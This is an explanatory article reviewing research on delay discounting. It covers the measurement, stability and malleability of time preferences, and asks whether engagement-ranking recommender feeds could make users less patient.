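# Can engagement-optimizing systems shift users' time preferences?

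## What is a time preference, and how is it measured?

A time preference is the weight a person gives to later outcomes compared with sooner ones. Someone who would rather have €15 today than €35 in two weeks gives later outcomes little weight. Economists use the idea to explain saving and borrowing, and psychologists use it to study addiction, where people also choose between something now and something better later.

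Recommender feeds offer a trade of this kind every day. A student with a free evening before an exam can study and benefit when she gets her result, or she can open a feed of posts that software has picked as the ones she is most likely to watch, and benefit at once. If she scrolls, the feed may only be making use of an impatience she already had. Or months of small immediate rewards may have made her less patient in general, so that she would now also choose differently about money or food, even away from her phone. The second possibility would matter more, but it is harder to establish. Testing it requires a definition of patience precise enough to measure.

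### Three models of discounting

Delay discounting means that a reward is worth less to a person now the longer they have to wait for it. Researchers mostly describe it with one of three formulas, which differ in whether they predict that a person who makes a plan will still want to keep it when the time comes. To compare them, suppose the student values an evening of scrolling at 10 on that evening, and a better exam result at 20 on the day it arrives, 14 days later.

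The economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 model is exponential: V = A × δ^D, where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days, V is the present value, and δ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. Each extra day of delay reduces the value by the same fraction. With δ = 0.94, the exam result is worth 20 × 0.94^14 = 8.4 on the evening, less than 10, so the student scrolls. Two weeks earlier, the student would still prefer scrolling, because adding the same number of days to both delays shrinks both values by the same factor. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, shows the converse, that if discounting depends only on the length of the delay and plans never reverse, the discount function must be exponential.

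The hyperbolic model is V = A/(1 + kD), where k is the discount rate and a larger k means more impatience. With k = 0.10 per day, a reward loses value at about 10% per day of delay at first, but the rate falls to about 4% per day at a delay of two weeks. This falling rate can reverse plans. Two weeks before the evening, the student values scrolling at 10/2.4 = 4.2 and studying at 20/3.8 = 5.3, so she plans to study. On the evening itself, scrolling is worth its full 10 and the exam result is worth 20/2.4 = 8.3. Her preference switches to scrolling four days before the evening.

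The quasi-hyperbolic model adds one parameter, β, to exponential discounting. An immediate reward keeps its full value, while a reward A delayed by D is worth β × δ^D × A, with β below 1. This extra weight on the present is called present bias, and it is stronger when β is lower. While both rewards are in the future, β reduces their values by the same proportion and doesn't affect which one is preferred, so until the day before, this student still plans to study. On the evening itself, β reduces only the value of the exam result.

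| Model | Two weeks before: scroll / study | On the evening: scroll / study | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.94) | 4.2 / 3.5 | 10 / 8.4 | Plans to scroll, scrolls |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.10) | 4.2 / 5.3 | 10 / 8.3 | Plans to study, scrolls |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.5, δ = 0.99) | 4.3 / 7.5 | 10 / 8.7 | Plans to study, scrolls |

Anyone who watched only the evening would see the same behavior in every row.

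People do reverse their choices as a reward gets closer. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, described by Cohen and colleagues, 51% of participants chose an unhealthy snack to eat a week later. When the day came, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and 83% chose an unhealthy one. In a 2007 study by McClure and colleagues, thirsty volunteers chose between two squirts of juice, five minutes apart. About 40% took the earlier squirt when it was available immediately, compared with about 20% when it was 20 minutes away. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting both fit such results, but some economists explain reversals by temptation, a short-lived pull toward an immediate good, without changing the discount function.

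### Estimating a discount rate

Researchers infer k from people's choices, usually between sums of money. A common instrument is the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which goes back to *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999). In that study, 56 heroin users and 60 controls of similar age chose between a smaller sum at once ($11 to $80) and a larger sum ($25 to $85) after a wait of one week to six months. The heroin users' discount rates were on average twice those of the controls.

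One item shows how the inference works. Schulz van Endert and Mohr (2020), in *Likes and impulsivity*, a Berlin study of smartphone use, asked participants to choose between €15 today and €35 in 13 days. A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when the two present values are equal:

15 = 35/(1 + 13k), so k = (35 − 15)/(15 × 13) ≈ 0.10 per day.

Someone who takes the €15 has a k above 0.10, and someone who waits has a k below it. A reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k, which at this threshold is just under ten days.

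A single answer shows only whether a person's discount rate is above or below one value, so the questionnaire tests many values. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition*, an anesthesia study that used nine of the items, calculates an indifference rate of 0.00016 for the choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days. Only a very patient person would wait for the extra dollar. At the other extreme, the choice between $11 today and $30 in a week has a rate of 0.25. *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, from the testing software CamCOPS, describes Kirby's scoring rule, which takes the geometric mean of the two rates on either side of the point where the person switches from the immediate to the delayed reward. A participant who waits for the €35 but takes the immediate money in an item with a rate of 0.04 would score √(0.04 × 0.10), or about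 0.06. Schulz van Endert and Mohr used a simpler score, the share of delayed rewards chosen, which does not assume that anyone discounts hyperbolically.

Economists more often use a multiple price list, which puts such choices in order: $10 today or $11 in a month, $10 today or $12 in a month, and so on. The row where the participant switches to the later payment gives the discount rate. A second list, with both dates in the future, isolates present bias. Suppose a participant is indifferent between $10 today and $12 in a month, and also between $10 in six months and $11 in seven. In the second list β cancels, so δ = 10/11 per month. In the first list 10 = β × δ × 12, so β = 11/12, or 0.92. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, a field experiment in rural China, used lists with these dates. Among participants in Yunnan who answered consistently, 48% of one experimental group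 and 55% of the other showed present bias over money.

Both calculations assume that $20 is worth exactly twice as much to the participant as $10. If the second ten dollars are worth less than the first, the participant has less reason to wait for a larger sum, and the researcher mistakes that for impatience. The error can be large. Cohen and colleagues report an average annual discount rate of 28% from a Danish study that ignored this diminishing value, and about 10% from a study of a similar Danish population that allowed for it.

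Convex time budgets, which Andreoni and Sprenger introduced in 2012, account for curvature by letting people split the money. *The cancellation heuristic in intertemporal choice shifts people's time preferences* describes a version in which participants divide 50 tokens between two dates. If a token is worth $0.16 today and $0.20 in five weeks, a participant can have $8 today, $10 later, or any mixture, such as $4 today and $5 later. Researchers can estimate both curvature and discounting from the same choices by looking at how the split changes with the token values and the dates.

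Most of these tasks are cheap only if participants aren't paid, so it matters whether people answer differently when the money is imaginary. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2022) tested this using price lists with 2,038 people, in a laboratory in Spain, in the field in Nigeria and online in the UK. The study compared imaginary payments, a one-in-ten chance of payment, and certain payment. On all four measures, it ruled out a difference from real payment of more than 0.18 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual variation between people. Hypothetical questionnaires are therefore a reasonable substitute for paid ones.

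### The trouble with money

It is much less settled whether money is the right reward to use. The models concern when a person enjoys something, but people who receive €15 can spend it later. Cohen and colleagues consider a 20-year-old who receives $100 and spreads it over a lifetime, as standard economic theory recommends. Her spending rises by about $5 a year, or roughly a penny a day. The payment date hardly matters to her, so she would sensibly answer the questionnaire by comparing the return on offer with the going interest rate, and her answers would reveal almost nothing about her patience.

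Some evidence suggests that people's choices about when to receive money don't reflect time preference alone. In one experiment covered by the review, more than half of the people who chose an immediate check over a larger one two weeks later waited more than two weeks to cash it. After their household finances improved, people in an American panel study from the early 1970s demanded a smaller premium for waiting. A student who looks more impatient on a money task than she did last year may therefore just be short of cash.

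Present bias is weaker for money than for things people consume on the spot. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had participants allocate both cash and tedious work between dates, and estimated β at 0.97 for the cash and 0.90 for the work. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) pooled 81 estimates from 62 papers and found an average β of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards such as food and effort. Correcting for selective reporting raised the money figure to 0.87. Only 13 of the estimates concern rewards other than money and the two confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is what one would expect. People consume a funny video on the spot, as they do food, so a researcher who uses a money questionnaire to study a feed's effects is using the kind of reward for which present bias is hardest to detect.

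### Discount rate, present bias, planning horizon and self-control

People use "impatient" for several conditions that can occur separately. The exponential student in the table has a high discount rate but no self-control problem, because she always meant to scroll. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, Arfer and Luhmann (2017) make the same point. They describe a person who consistently prefers television to exercise as having a taste for immediate gratification, whereas a failure of self-control would require first choosing exercise and then backing out.

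A person's planning horizon is how far ahead they look when deciding, which is different from how steeply they discount the future. A student might care a lot about an exam whenever she thinks of it but rarely think past the weekend. Her behavior on a single evening would look like steep discounting.

| Concept | What it describes | Typical instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate (k) | How steeply value falls with delay | Monetary Choice Questionnaire; one price list |
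| Present bias (β) | Extra weight on the present over all later moments | Two price lists, one starting today and one later; convex time budgets with and without an immediate date |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead a person looks | Questionnaires on future time perspective, a related trait |
| Self-control problem | Doing more of something now than one's earlier plan allowed | A recorded plan set against later behavior; self-control scales as a rough substitute |

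The instruments in the lower half are weaker. Schulz van Endert and Mohr found no established test of healthy adults' ability to imagine the future, so they used a 12-item scale of how much people consider distant consequences. For self-control, they used a 13-item self-report scale and a Go/No-Go task, in which participants press a key when they see a green circle and hold back when they see a red X. Holding back a keypress for a fraction of a second is quite different from keeping a promise to study, and neither instrument records anyone's plan. Augenblick and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people keep their plans. They asked people to schedule work for future weeks, then let some of them revise the schedule when the time came. Participants tended to postpone the work.

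Scores on these instruments are only weakly related. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of 204 students in which patience over money had a correlation of 0.18 with scores on a self-control scale. So lower self-control scores in a phone study don't establish that participants discount the future more steeply.

### How well do the tests predict behavior?

Measures of time preference don't predict behavior very well. In almost every study that Cohen and colleagues reviewed, these measures explain less than 5% of the differences between people in behavior such as saving, smoking or exercise. One of the more careful studies, by Chabris and colleagues, examined 20 such relationships, and in the median case the discount rate explained 0.5% of the differences. When the researchers combined the behaviors into an index, the figure rose to about 10%, which suggests that a weak general tendency exists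 but is obscured by a lot of noise.

Arfer and Luhmann set a harder test by asking whether a score could predict the behavior of people whose data had not been used to fit the statistical model. The scores failed to do this for 181 online participants and 10 everyday behaviors, including tobacco use, flossing and credit-card late fees. The results were nearly as bad for 7,127 Americans from a national survey and 40 behaviors, even though many of the associations were statistically significant. The best case was having a retirement account, which the model predicted correctly 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common answer. Unreliable tests probably don't explain these results, since people in the online study gave much the same answers a month later. The online tests also included pairs of rewards with and without a delay before the earlier one. On average, participants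 did not plan to be more patient in the future than in the present, which casts some doubt on the idea that money tasks detect self-control problems.

A measure that only weakly predicts individual behavior can still detect differences between large groups. In a Swedish study of about 12,000 people, the 13% who at age 13 preferred about $130 immediately to $1,300 in five years went on to have worse average outcomes in education, earnings and health. But the link between money tasks and everyday behavior is weak enough that a feed could change how a student spends her evenings without changing her score on a money task, or change her score with little visible effect on her evenings.

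### How an engagement-based ranker works

An engagement-optimizing system is a recommender or other software that selects what to show in order to raise predicted engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time and return visits. Large social platforms make this selection in stages. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes a first filter that cuts perhaps millions of items to around 500 that might interest the user. A ranking stage then scores each remaining item by how engaging it is likely to be, and a last stage adjusts the order based on how the items relate to each other. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's early stage similarly forwards a few hundred candidates to the ranker.

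The score is usually a weighted sum. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the one Meta uses for Instagram's main feed. For each candidate post, a large model predicts how likely the viewer is to like, comment on or share it, and how many seconds they will spend on it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results, with some further adjustments. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) notes that short-video services rely on expected watch time and the share of the video the viewer is expected to finish.

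The weights given to different types of engagement strongly affect how a feed ranks posts. X, formerly Twitter, published some of the weights used in its "Heavy Ranker" model, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reuses them in a simulation: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Take a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply. Counting only these three actions, it scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. A second post with chances of 4%, 1% and 3% scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.435. The second post scores more than twice as high, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. PPC Land (2026) reported that the feed code X released in January 2026 ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, so this example shows how a weighted score behaves but may not match X's current feed.

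Meta tunes Instagram's weights through live experiments against a few company-wide metrics. Chen and colleagues report that changes like those they propose have raised the number of sessions and daily active users across Meta's apps.

What the viewer does next becomes data for later predictions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) presents a simple model of this loop, in which the odds of what a user sees next depend on her past engagement, how much of each item she watched, and how popular the item is with everyone else. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflects her habit rather than the particular post. Chen and colleagues argue for keeping that habit in the score, with its own weight, because they consider a habitual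 liker's likes real engagement. The viewing log used for such predictions records what a student watched and for how long, but not what she had planned to do that evening, so students with the same viewing leave the same record whether they had meant to scroll or to study.

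## Are discount rates stable traits?

Many psychologists treat delay discounting as a trait. Their main evidence is that people who take the same test twice tend to get similar scores. If a person's discount rate stayed the same throughout adulthood, a feed could only exploit the impatience its users already had.

Discount rates can be stable in two ways. Rank-order stability means that people keep their places relative to one another, so the most impatient person on the first test is still the most impatient on the second. Researchers measure it with the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is close to 1 when people keep their places and close to 0 when the first score doesn't predict the second. The second kind is stability of the group's average, which can change even when everyone keeps their place. A feed that made its users less patient in general would change the average,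 but most of the retest evidence is about ranks.

### What happens when people take the test twice

In a 2009 study, Kirby measured students' discount rates three times. The correlation was 0.77 between the first two sessions, five weeks apart, 0.71 over the following year, and 0.63 over the full 57 weeks. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* and other later papers use the study as a benchmark.

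Teenagers' rankings are about as stable. In *Long-term test-retest reliability of delayed reward discounting in adolescents* (2015), 126 people first tested at 16 and 111 first tested at 18 took the test again two years later. The correlation between the two tests was 0.67 for the younger group and 0.76 for the older group. The average discount rate fell modestly between tests, so the teenagers became somewhat more patient while mostly keeping their rank order. Rats can also keep their rank order while their average changes. In *Isolating the delay component of impulsive choice in adolescent rats*, the animals' first scores accounted for 76% of the variation in their second scores, yet average discounting rose between the tests, either because the rats were growing up or because of what they had experienced.

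Adults choosing between real sums of money were less consistent. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger (2015) studied visitors to a Boston center that helps people on low incomes with their tax returns. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 at a later date and a smaller sum sooner, and one participant in ten was paid according to one of those choices. Among the 203 people who took part both times and answered consistently, the point at which they switched to the later payment had a correlation of 0.43 between the two years. The parameters calculated from those switching points were less correlated, at 0.36 for β and 0.25 for δ. Across all 1,446 consistent sets of answers, however, the averages barely changed. The estimate of β was 0.71 in 2007 and differed by less than 0.01 in 2008, and the monthly δ stayed at 0.95. The World Bank's *How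 stable are time preferences* contrasts the Boston results with those of Dean and Sautmann, who found less stability among 1,017 households.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability of delay* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest summary, pooling 262 measures from 39 samples. The average retest correlation was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.72. It was highest for adults, for money, and for people who took the second test within a month. The average change between tests was 0.048 standard deviations of individual change, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15, so the data are consistent with no change. At a correlation of 0.67, the standard deviation of individual change is about 0.8 times the standard deviation between people, so even the top of the interval is a shift of only about 0.12 between-person standard deviations.

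Adults of different ages also have similar discount rates. Seaman and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal discounting across adulthood*, pooled 37 studies and found no sizeable relation between age and discounting, although older participants in Boston were slightly more impatient. By contrast, discounting rises rapidly from childhood to middle adolescence and settles in late adolescence, according to *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults*. The adult studies compared people of different ages at about the same time, so they would not detect an influence that had changed the discount rates of young and old alike.

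### How much of the instability is measurement error?

A retest correlation can be below 1 even if nobody's patience changed. People misread questions, and someone who is almost indifferent between two payments may choose one today and the other next month. Retests after a short gap show roughly how much this lowers the correlation, since patience presumably changes little in a few days. In *Delay discounting rates are temporally stable*, 53 staff and students at an Australian university took a test twice, two weeks apart, and the correlation was 0.75. In the virtual reality study, the sessions were an average of about four days apart, and agreement was around 0.7 on one method of analysis and higher on the others. So a typical test might give a correlation of about 0.75 even if nobody's patience changed.

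A standard correction for measurement error divides the long-run correlation by the short-run one. For Kirby's students, this puts the stability of their underlying discount rates over 57 weeks at 0.82 (0.63/0.77). That is probably a little too high, because the correction treats all change in the first five weeks as error. Even at 0.82, if the spread between people stayed the same, the typical student's underlying score would have moved up or down by about 0.6 standard deviations (√(2 × (1 − 0.82)) = 0.6).

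Meier and Sprenger simulated people whose preferences never changed but whose choices contained random error. With an error rate close to those in earlier studies, the simulated choices had a correlation of 0.45 from one year to the next, almost the same as the 0.46 for individual choices in the real data, so error at that rate might explain all of the instability. But the error rate they estimated from their own participants was much higher, and with that rate the simulated correlation fell to 0.09. The simulated people also had identical preferences, so the 0.45 arose only because some offers appeal to nearly everyone and others to few. The simulation makes it plausible that people with fixed preferences would give different answers from year to year, but it can't establish that the preferences of the people in Boston were fixed.

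Some evidence suggests that part of the instability is real change in people's discounting. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, 97 people took both the Monetary Choice Questionnaire and a new mobile test in each of two phases. The two tests correlated at 0.76 and 0.72 within the phases, but the questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.51 between phases. Random error alone could not explain this, because a questionnaire that unreliable would not agree so well with a different test. Something temporary, such as a person's mood or finances, probably affected both tests within a phase. The new test was steadier over time, at roughly 0.7, and the sample was small, so I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

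### What twin studies add

Differences in discounting could last because of genes, or because people tend to keep the same families, incomes and neighborhoods. Researchers sometimes take stability as a sign of genetic influence. *Economic and social deprivation predicts impulsive choice in children*, for example, suggests that because these differences last throughout life, a large part of them may be heritable.

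Twin studies try to separate these explanations by estimating heritability, the share of the differences between people in a particular population that comes from differences in their genes. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, any extra resemblance between identical twins must be genetic. The simplest formula subtracts the fraternal-twin correlation from the identical-twin correlation and doubles the result, so correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 would give a heritability of 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 40%.

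*The Heritability of Economic Preferences* (Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo, 2023) pooled four twin studies of discounting and estimated its heritability at 38%, with a confidence interval of 16% to 59%. Estimates from the individual studies ranged from 18% among Swedes in their fifties and sixties to 62% among American teenagers. Measurement error tends to lower heritability estimates because it makes twins look less alike than they are.

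Kettlewell and colleagues got a very different result when they had 560 pairs of adult Australian twins choose between real payments. Their preferred model attributed none of the differences in discounting to genes and 33% to the environment the twins shared. Unlike the earlier studies, this model allowed for each extra dollar being worth less to a person than the last. The researchers suggested that the earlier studies had picked up genetic differences in attitudes to risk. However, another model in the appendix to the published version, *An analysis of heritability in preferences using behavioral models of decision-making*, makes the same allowance and attributes 25% to genes and 3% to the shared environment. Both models were fitted to the same choices, so the estimate depends heavily on how researchers model them.

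DNA data suggest that genes have some influence on discount rates. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the DNA and questionnaire answers of 134,935 customers of the testing company 23andMe. Common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the differences in discount rates. Such studies usually give lower figures than twin studies, partly because they miss rare variants.

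### From "stable" to "cannot be changed"

Even if discount rates are fairly stable and partly heritable, a feed might still be able to change them. In an invented example, five students face the choice from the previous section, between an evening of scrolling worth 10 and studying for an exam result worth 20 in 14 days. Over a year, something doubles every student's k.

| Student | k before | Exam result's value on the evening | k after | Exam result's value on the evening |
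|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.02 | 15.6 (studies) | 0.04 | 12.8 (studies) |
| Ben | 0.04 | 12.8 (studies) | 0.08 | 9.4 (scrolls) |
| Chloe | 0.05 | 11.8 (studies) | 0.10 | 8.3 (scrolls) |
| Dan | 0.06 | 10.9 (studies) | 0.12 | 7.5 (scrolls) |
| Eva | 0.10 | 8.3 (scrolls) | 0.20 | 5.3 (scrolls) |

Four of the five study before the change, and only Ana does afterwards. The correlation between the two columns of k is still exactly 1, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't affect a correlation. If a noisy test would have given a correlation of 0.67 without the doubling, it would also give 0.67 with it (on the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use for k), and the change would show up only in the average.

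Conversely, a stable average can hide changes in individuals. If half the students became more patient and the other half less patient by the same proportion, the average on the logarithmic scale wouldn't change. A retest study therefore needs to report both figures, as Gelino and colleagues do.

Even together, the two figures describe stability only under the conditions in which people took the tests. Someone who scrolled for two hours a day at the time of both tests could get the same score twice, even if the feed had made her less patient years earlier. Meier and Sprenger collected their data before most Americans owned a smartphone, so their stable averages come from people most of whom had not yet had a feed on their phones. Neither case shows what happens when a patient person starts using a feed heavily.

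High heritability is also compatible with a change in everyone's discount rate. Suppose that every difference between the five students came from their genes. Heritability would be 100% both before and after the doubling, even though the cause of the doubling was entirely external. Height is highly heritable, but average heights rose in many countries during the twentieth century as nutrition improved. Heritability can also vary within a population. One twin study cited in *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* put the heritability of discounting at 30% at age 12 and 51% at age 14. *The Genoeconomics of Impulsive Intertemporal Choice* (2026), a review of the genetic evidence, treats discounting as both genetically influenced and modifiable.

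### What the trait view gets right

The trait view still has considerable support. A retest correlation of 0.67 is respectable by the standards of personality research. Meier and Sprenger note that the main personality traits reach 0.6 to 0.8, but usually with hundreds of questions, while single questions tend to reach 0.3 or less. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire has 27 questions.

Discounting is also associated with important socio-economic and health variables, though its links to personality are small, according to a literature review by Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*. Thorpe and colleagues found that the genetic influences on steeper discounting overlap with those on less education (a genetic correlation of −0.57), smoking (0.32) and higher body mass index (0.29). Many such overlaps remained after they removed the genetic influences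 that discounting shares with education, intelligence and executive function. In hospital records from 66,917 people, a genetic score for discounting was associated with 212 medical conditions. These associations don't establish that impatience causes poor health, and money tasks still predict an individual's behavior only weakly. But such a pattern would be unlikely if discounting scores reflected only a passing mood.

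The Boston study also offers a limited test of whether discount rates change when circumstances do. Between the two years, income rose by at least 30% for 27% of the returning participants and fell by at least 30% for 17%. These changes did not reliably predict who became more or less patient. With only 203 people, the study could have missed a modest effect, but if discount rates closely followed circumstances, it would probably have shown some sign of it.

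Average discount rates hardly changed between the first and second tests across 39 samples, which is perhaps the best evidence for the trait view. Between tests, people change jobs, fall ill, take up new habits and read alarming news. If such ordinary experiences often made whole groups more impatient, the averages should have moved more. Anyone who thinks feeds have a large effect on most users has to explain why feeds differ from these other experiences.

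A small effect, or a large one on a few people, is harder to rule out. If one user in ten became more impatient by half a standard deviation and the rest didn't change, the group's average would move by 0.05 standard deviations, which is well within the range consistent with Gelino and colleagues' results. A retest study would have to record how much each participant used a feed to find those users.

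## Can training or circumstances change how patient people are?

Retest studies mostly follow people whose patience nobody has tried to change. To find out whether it can be changed, researchers compare people who have had a particular experience with similar people who haven't, preferably assigning the experience at random. They have done this with school lessons, short exercises in imagining the future, and laboratory stress tests. To study poverty, war and natural disasters, they often have to rely on events that affected only some people.

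### A model of learned patience

Economists traditionally treated time preferences as fixed. *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (Becker and Mulligan, 1997) instead models people who make an effort to discount the future less. People give distant pleasures little weight partly because those pleasures are hard to picture, and picturing them takes time and attention. In the model, people make this effort as long as they value the extra weight on the future more than the time and attention it takes.

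If imagining a future reward makes people more patient but takes effort, people with less to look forward to have less reason to make that effort. Suppose a student values an exam result two weeks away at only 40% of its full value of 20. It is then worth 8 to her, so she prefers an evening of scrolling, worth 10, to studying. If she spends a while imagining the day the result arrives, the weight rises to 60% and the result is worth 12. Subtracting 1 for the effort leaves 11, so she now prefers to study. Another student, for whom the same result has a full value of only 4, would gain 0.8 from imagining it. That is less than the 1 subtracted for the effort, so she wouldn't bother.

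In this model, circumstances affect patience by changing how much people have to look forward to. Wealth makes people more patient because it makes their future more pleasant, and a high risk of death makes them less patient because they may not live to enjoy it. A harmful addiction makes the future worse, which weakens the incentive to think about it. By the same logic, a feed could reduce a user's patience by damaging her prospects, or by always offering something more entertaining to do than think about the future. The model only shows that these effects are possible and does not estimate their size.

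The prediction about mortality has some support. Sunde, Falk and Hermle (2026), in *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, combined survey answers from 80,000 people in 76 countries with tables of life expectancy at each age. Among people of the same age, those with a longer life expectancy were more patient. But people with longer life expectancies also tend to differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that having more years ahead made them more patient.

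### Lessons in patience

The best-known attempt to teach patience took place in state elementary schools in Istanbul. Alan and Ertac (2017), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, adapted Becker and Mulligan's model to a child at school. The child starts with a discount factor δ₀, which depends on her background and on what her parents have done to develop it. After the lessons it becomes

δ₁ = ψ(e(I), δ₀),

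where I is the teacher's investment, e is the effort the child makes to imagine the future, and ψ is a function that rises with e. Good teaching makes the effort easier, or makes its benefits clearer, and so raises δ₁. The model leaves open whether teachers can make up for what parents haven't done. If the two investments work only in combination, lessons won't help a child whose parents made none.

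Third and fourth graders took the lessons for at least two hours a week over eight weeks. In the first week, they read about Zeynep, a girl who wants a bicycle but is tempted to spend her money on other things. A time machine lets her visit one future in which she has saved for the bicycle and another in which she hasn't. The class then built its own time machine and pretended to travel to dates such as the end of the semester.

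Alan and Ertac randomly chose which schools would start the lessons in spring 2013. Another group started that fall, and the rest never received them. The researchers measured patience by having children choose between fewer gifts sooner and more gifts later, and gave them the gifts they chose. Children who had taken the lessons needed a smaller reward for waiting and put off more of their gifts to the later date. A year after the lessons, they were also about 10 percentage points less likely to have a low grade for behavior. The difference in patience was still there in March 2016, almost three years after the first lessons, but mainly among girls, stronger students, and children whose choices had been consistent over time at the start.

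The children may simply have learned which answer adults like. To guard against this, Alan and Ertac didn't tell the teachers that anyone would measure the results, and they asked them not to push children toward waiting. One story featured twin sisters with different time preferences, and the class discussed how a person might choose not to wait and have no regrets. The effect also appeared when children chose anonymously. The behavior grades are weaker evidence against this explanation, because schools award them and teachers knew who had taken the lessons.

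Results elsewhere have been weaker. *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?* (Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch, 2023) pooled eleven randomized trials of such programs, all of which measured patience with choices that had real consequences.

| Participants | Program | Effect on patience |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school, Italy | 1 hour on saving | None detected |
| Primary school, Turkey | About 16 hours (the Istanbul lessons) | More patient, almost three years later |
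| Primary school, Bangladesh | 14 hours | More patient in grade 2, no evidence of an effect in grades 3 to 5 |
| Ages 14–16, Germany | 4.5 hours of financial education | None detected, but choices more consistent over time |
| Age 15, Spain | 10 hours of financial education | None detected overall |
| Age 16, Germany | 8 hours of financial education | None detected |
| Age 18, Tanzania | Television series in 11 episodes | None detected |
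| Average age 21, Liberia | Cognitive behavioral therapy for criminal young men | None detected |
| Average age 24, Uganda | 15 hours of financial education in youth clubs | None detected after one year or five |
| Average age 37, Tanzania | 21 sessions of business training | Women more patient, men unchanged |
| Ages 16–82, Uganda | One-day financial training | More patient up to age 24, no change above |

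On average, the programs reduced impatience by 0.056 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The estimate in an earlier draft, Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2022), was 0.081, based on nine trials, and its interval also included zero. In the 2023 analysis, the estimated effect was about 0.18 standard deviations for children in elementary school, but it shrank with age and was indistinguishable from zero for people in their twenties. Even 0.18 is modest, since it means that a randomly chosen child who had taken such a program would be more patient than a randomly chosen child who hadn't about 55% of the time.

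Age doesn't explain all the differences in the table. The Istanbul lessons worked for third and fourth graders, while a program of similar length in Bangladesh had no detectable effect at those ages. Kaiser and colleagues estimate that effects fade out about 20 months after a program ends, but the effects in Istanbul lasted longer. Only three trials were in primary schools, so the estimate for young children depends a lot on which programs the researchers happened to test.

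Comparing age groups within a single trial avoids some of this trouble. Kaiser and colleagues invited shop owners in half of 108 Ugandan villages to a day of training on budgeting, saving and borrowing. About 15 months later, they offered people in all the villages choices such as 5,400 shillings today, 6,000 in a month, or half of each. The analysis covers the 1,217 people whose answers were consistent. The control group assigned 69% of the money to the earlier date, and the trained group assigned a similar share. But among the 209 people aged 24 or under, training reduced that share by 14.6 percentage points, from 77%. Young people in the trained villages were also 10 percentage points more likely to report having savings. Their discount factors rose, but their present bias (β) didn't change. People over 24 showed no sign of an effect.

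Kaiser and colleagues consider other explanations for the young people's choices. Training might have taught them to compare the offer with outside interest rates, or given them better access to cash, so that they could afford to wait. But their understanding of interest and inflation didn't improve, and their borrowing and profits didn't change. The effect was largest among the youngest participants and faded gradually as the researchers added older ones, so the choice of 24 as the cut-off doesn't explain the result either.

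Still, an effect of half a standard deviation is suspiciously large for a course of four to six hours, measured more than a year later. Only about 70% of those invited attended, so if the training had no effect on the rest, its effect on attendees would be around 0.7 standard deviations. Fifteen hours of financial education in Ugandan youth clubs, for people of about the same age, had no detectable effect. The trial of the shorter course is reasonable evidence that young people's patience is easier to change than older people's, but a larger sample of young people would probably show a smaller effect.

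### Short exercises and reworded questions

Researchers report success much more often in single-session experiments. Rung and Madden's systematic review covered 92 articles on reducing impatient choice, including experiments on animals and children. Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reviewed 98 studies of people aged 12 and over and concluded that discounting is highly changeable and depends on context. Most of these studies changed something just before or during the test and measured discounting straight away.

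Some studies changed only the wording of the question. An experimenter can offer €15 today or €35 in 13 days, or can add that taking the €15 today means getting nothing in 13 days. If a student switches to the €35 after reading the added words, she has probably noticed something about the offer that she had overlooked. That is no reason to expect her to be more patient in other decisions, such as whether to study the following week. These results show how easily a measure of patience can move, but they are poor evidence that time preferences can change.

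Episodic future thinking comes closer to what Becker and Mulligan had in mind. Participants imagine specific events in their own future in detail, such as a friend's wedding in two months, and think of them while choosing between sooner and later rewards. Across 48 articles, the exercise shifted choices about money or health toward the later benefit by about 0.44 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). The effect was larger when the imagined events were positive and vivid. *Bleak Present, Bright Future* (2017) reports two experiments in which doing the exercise online also reduced discounting.

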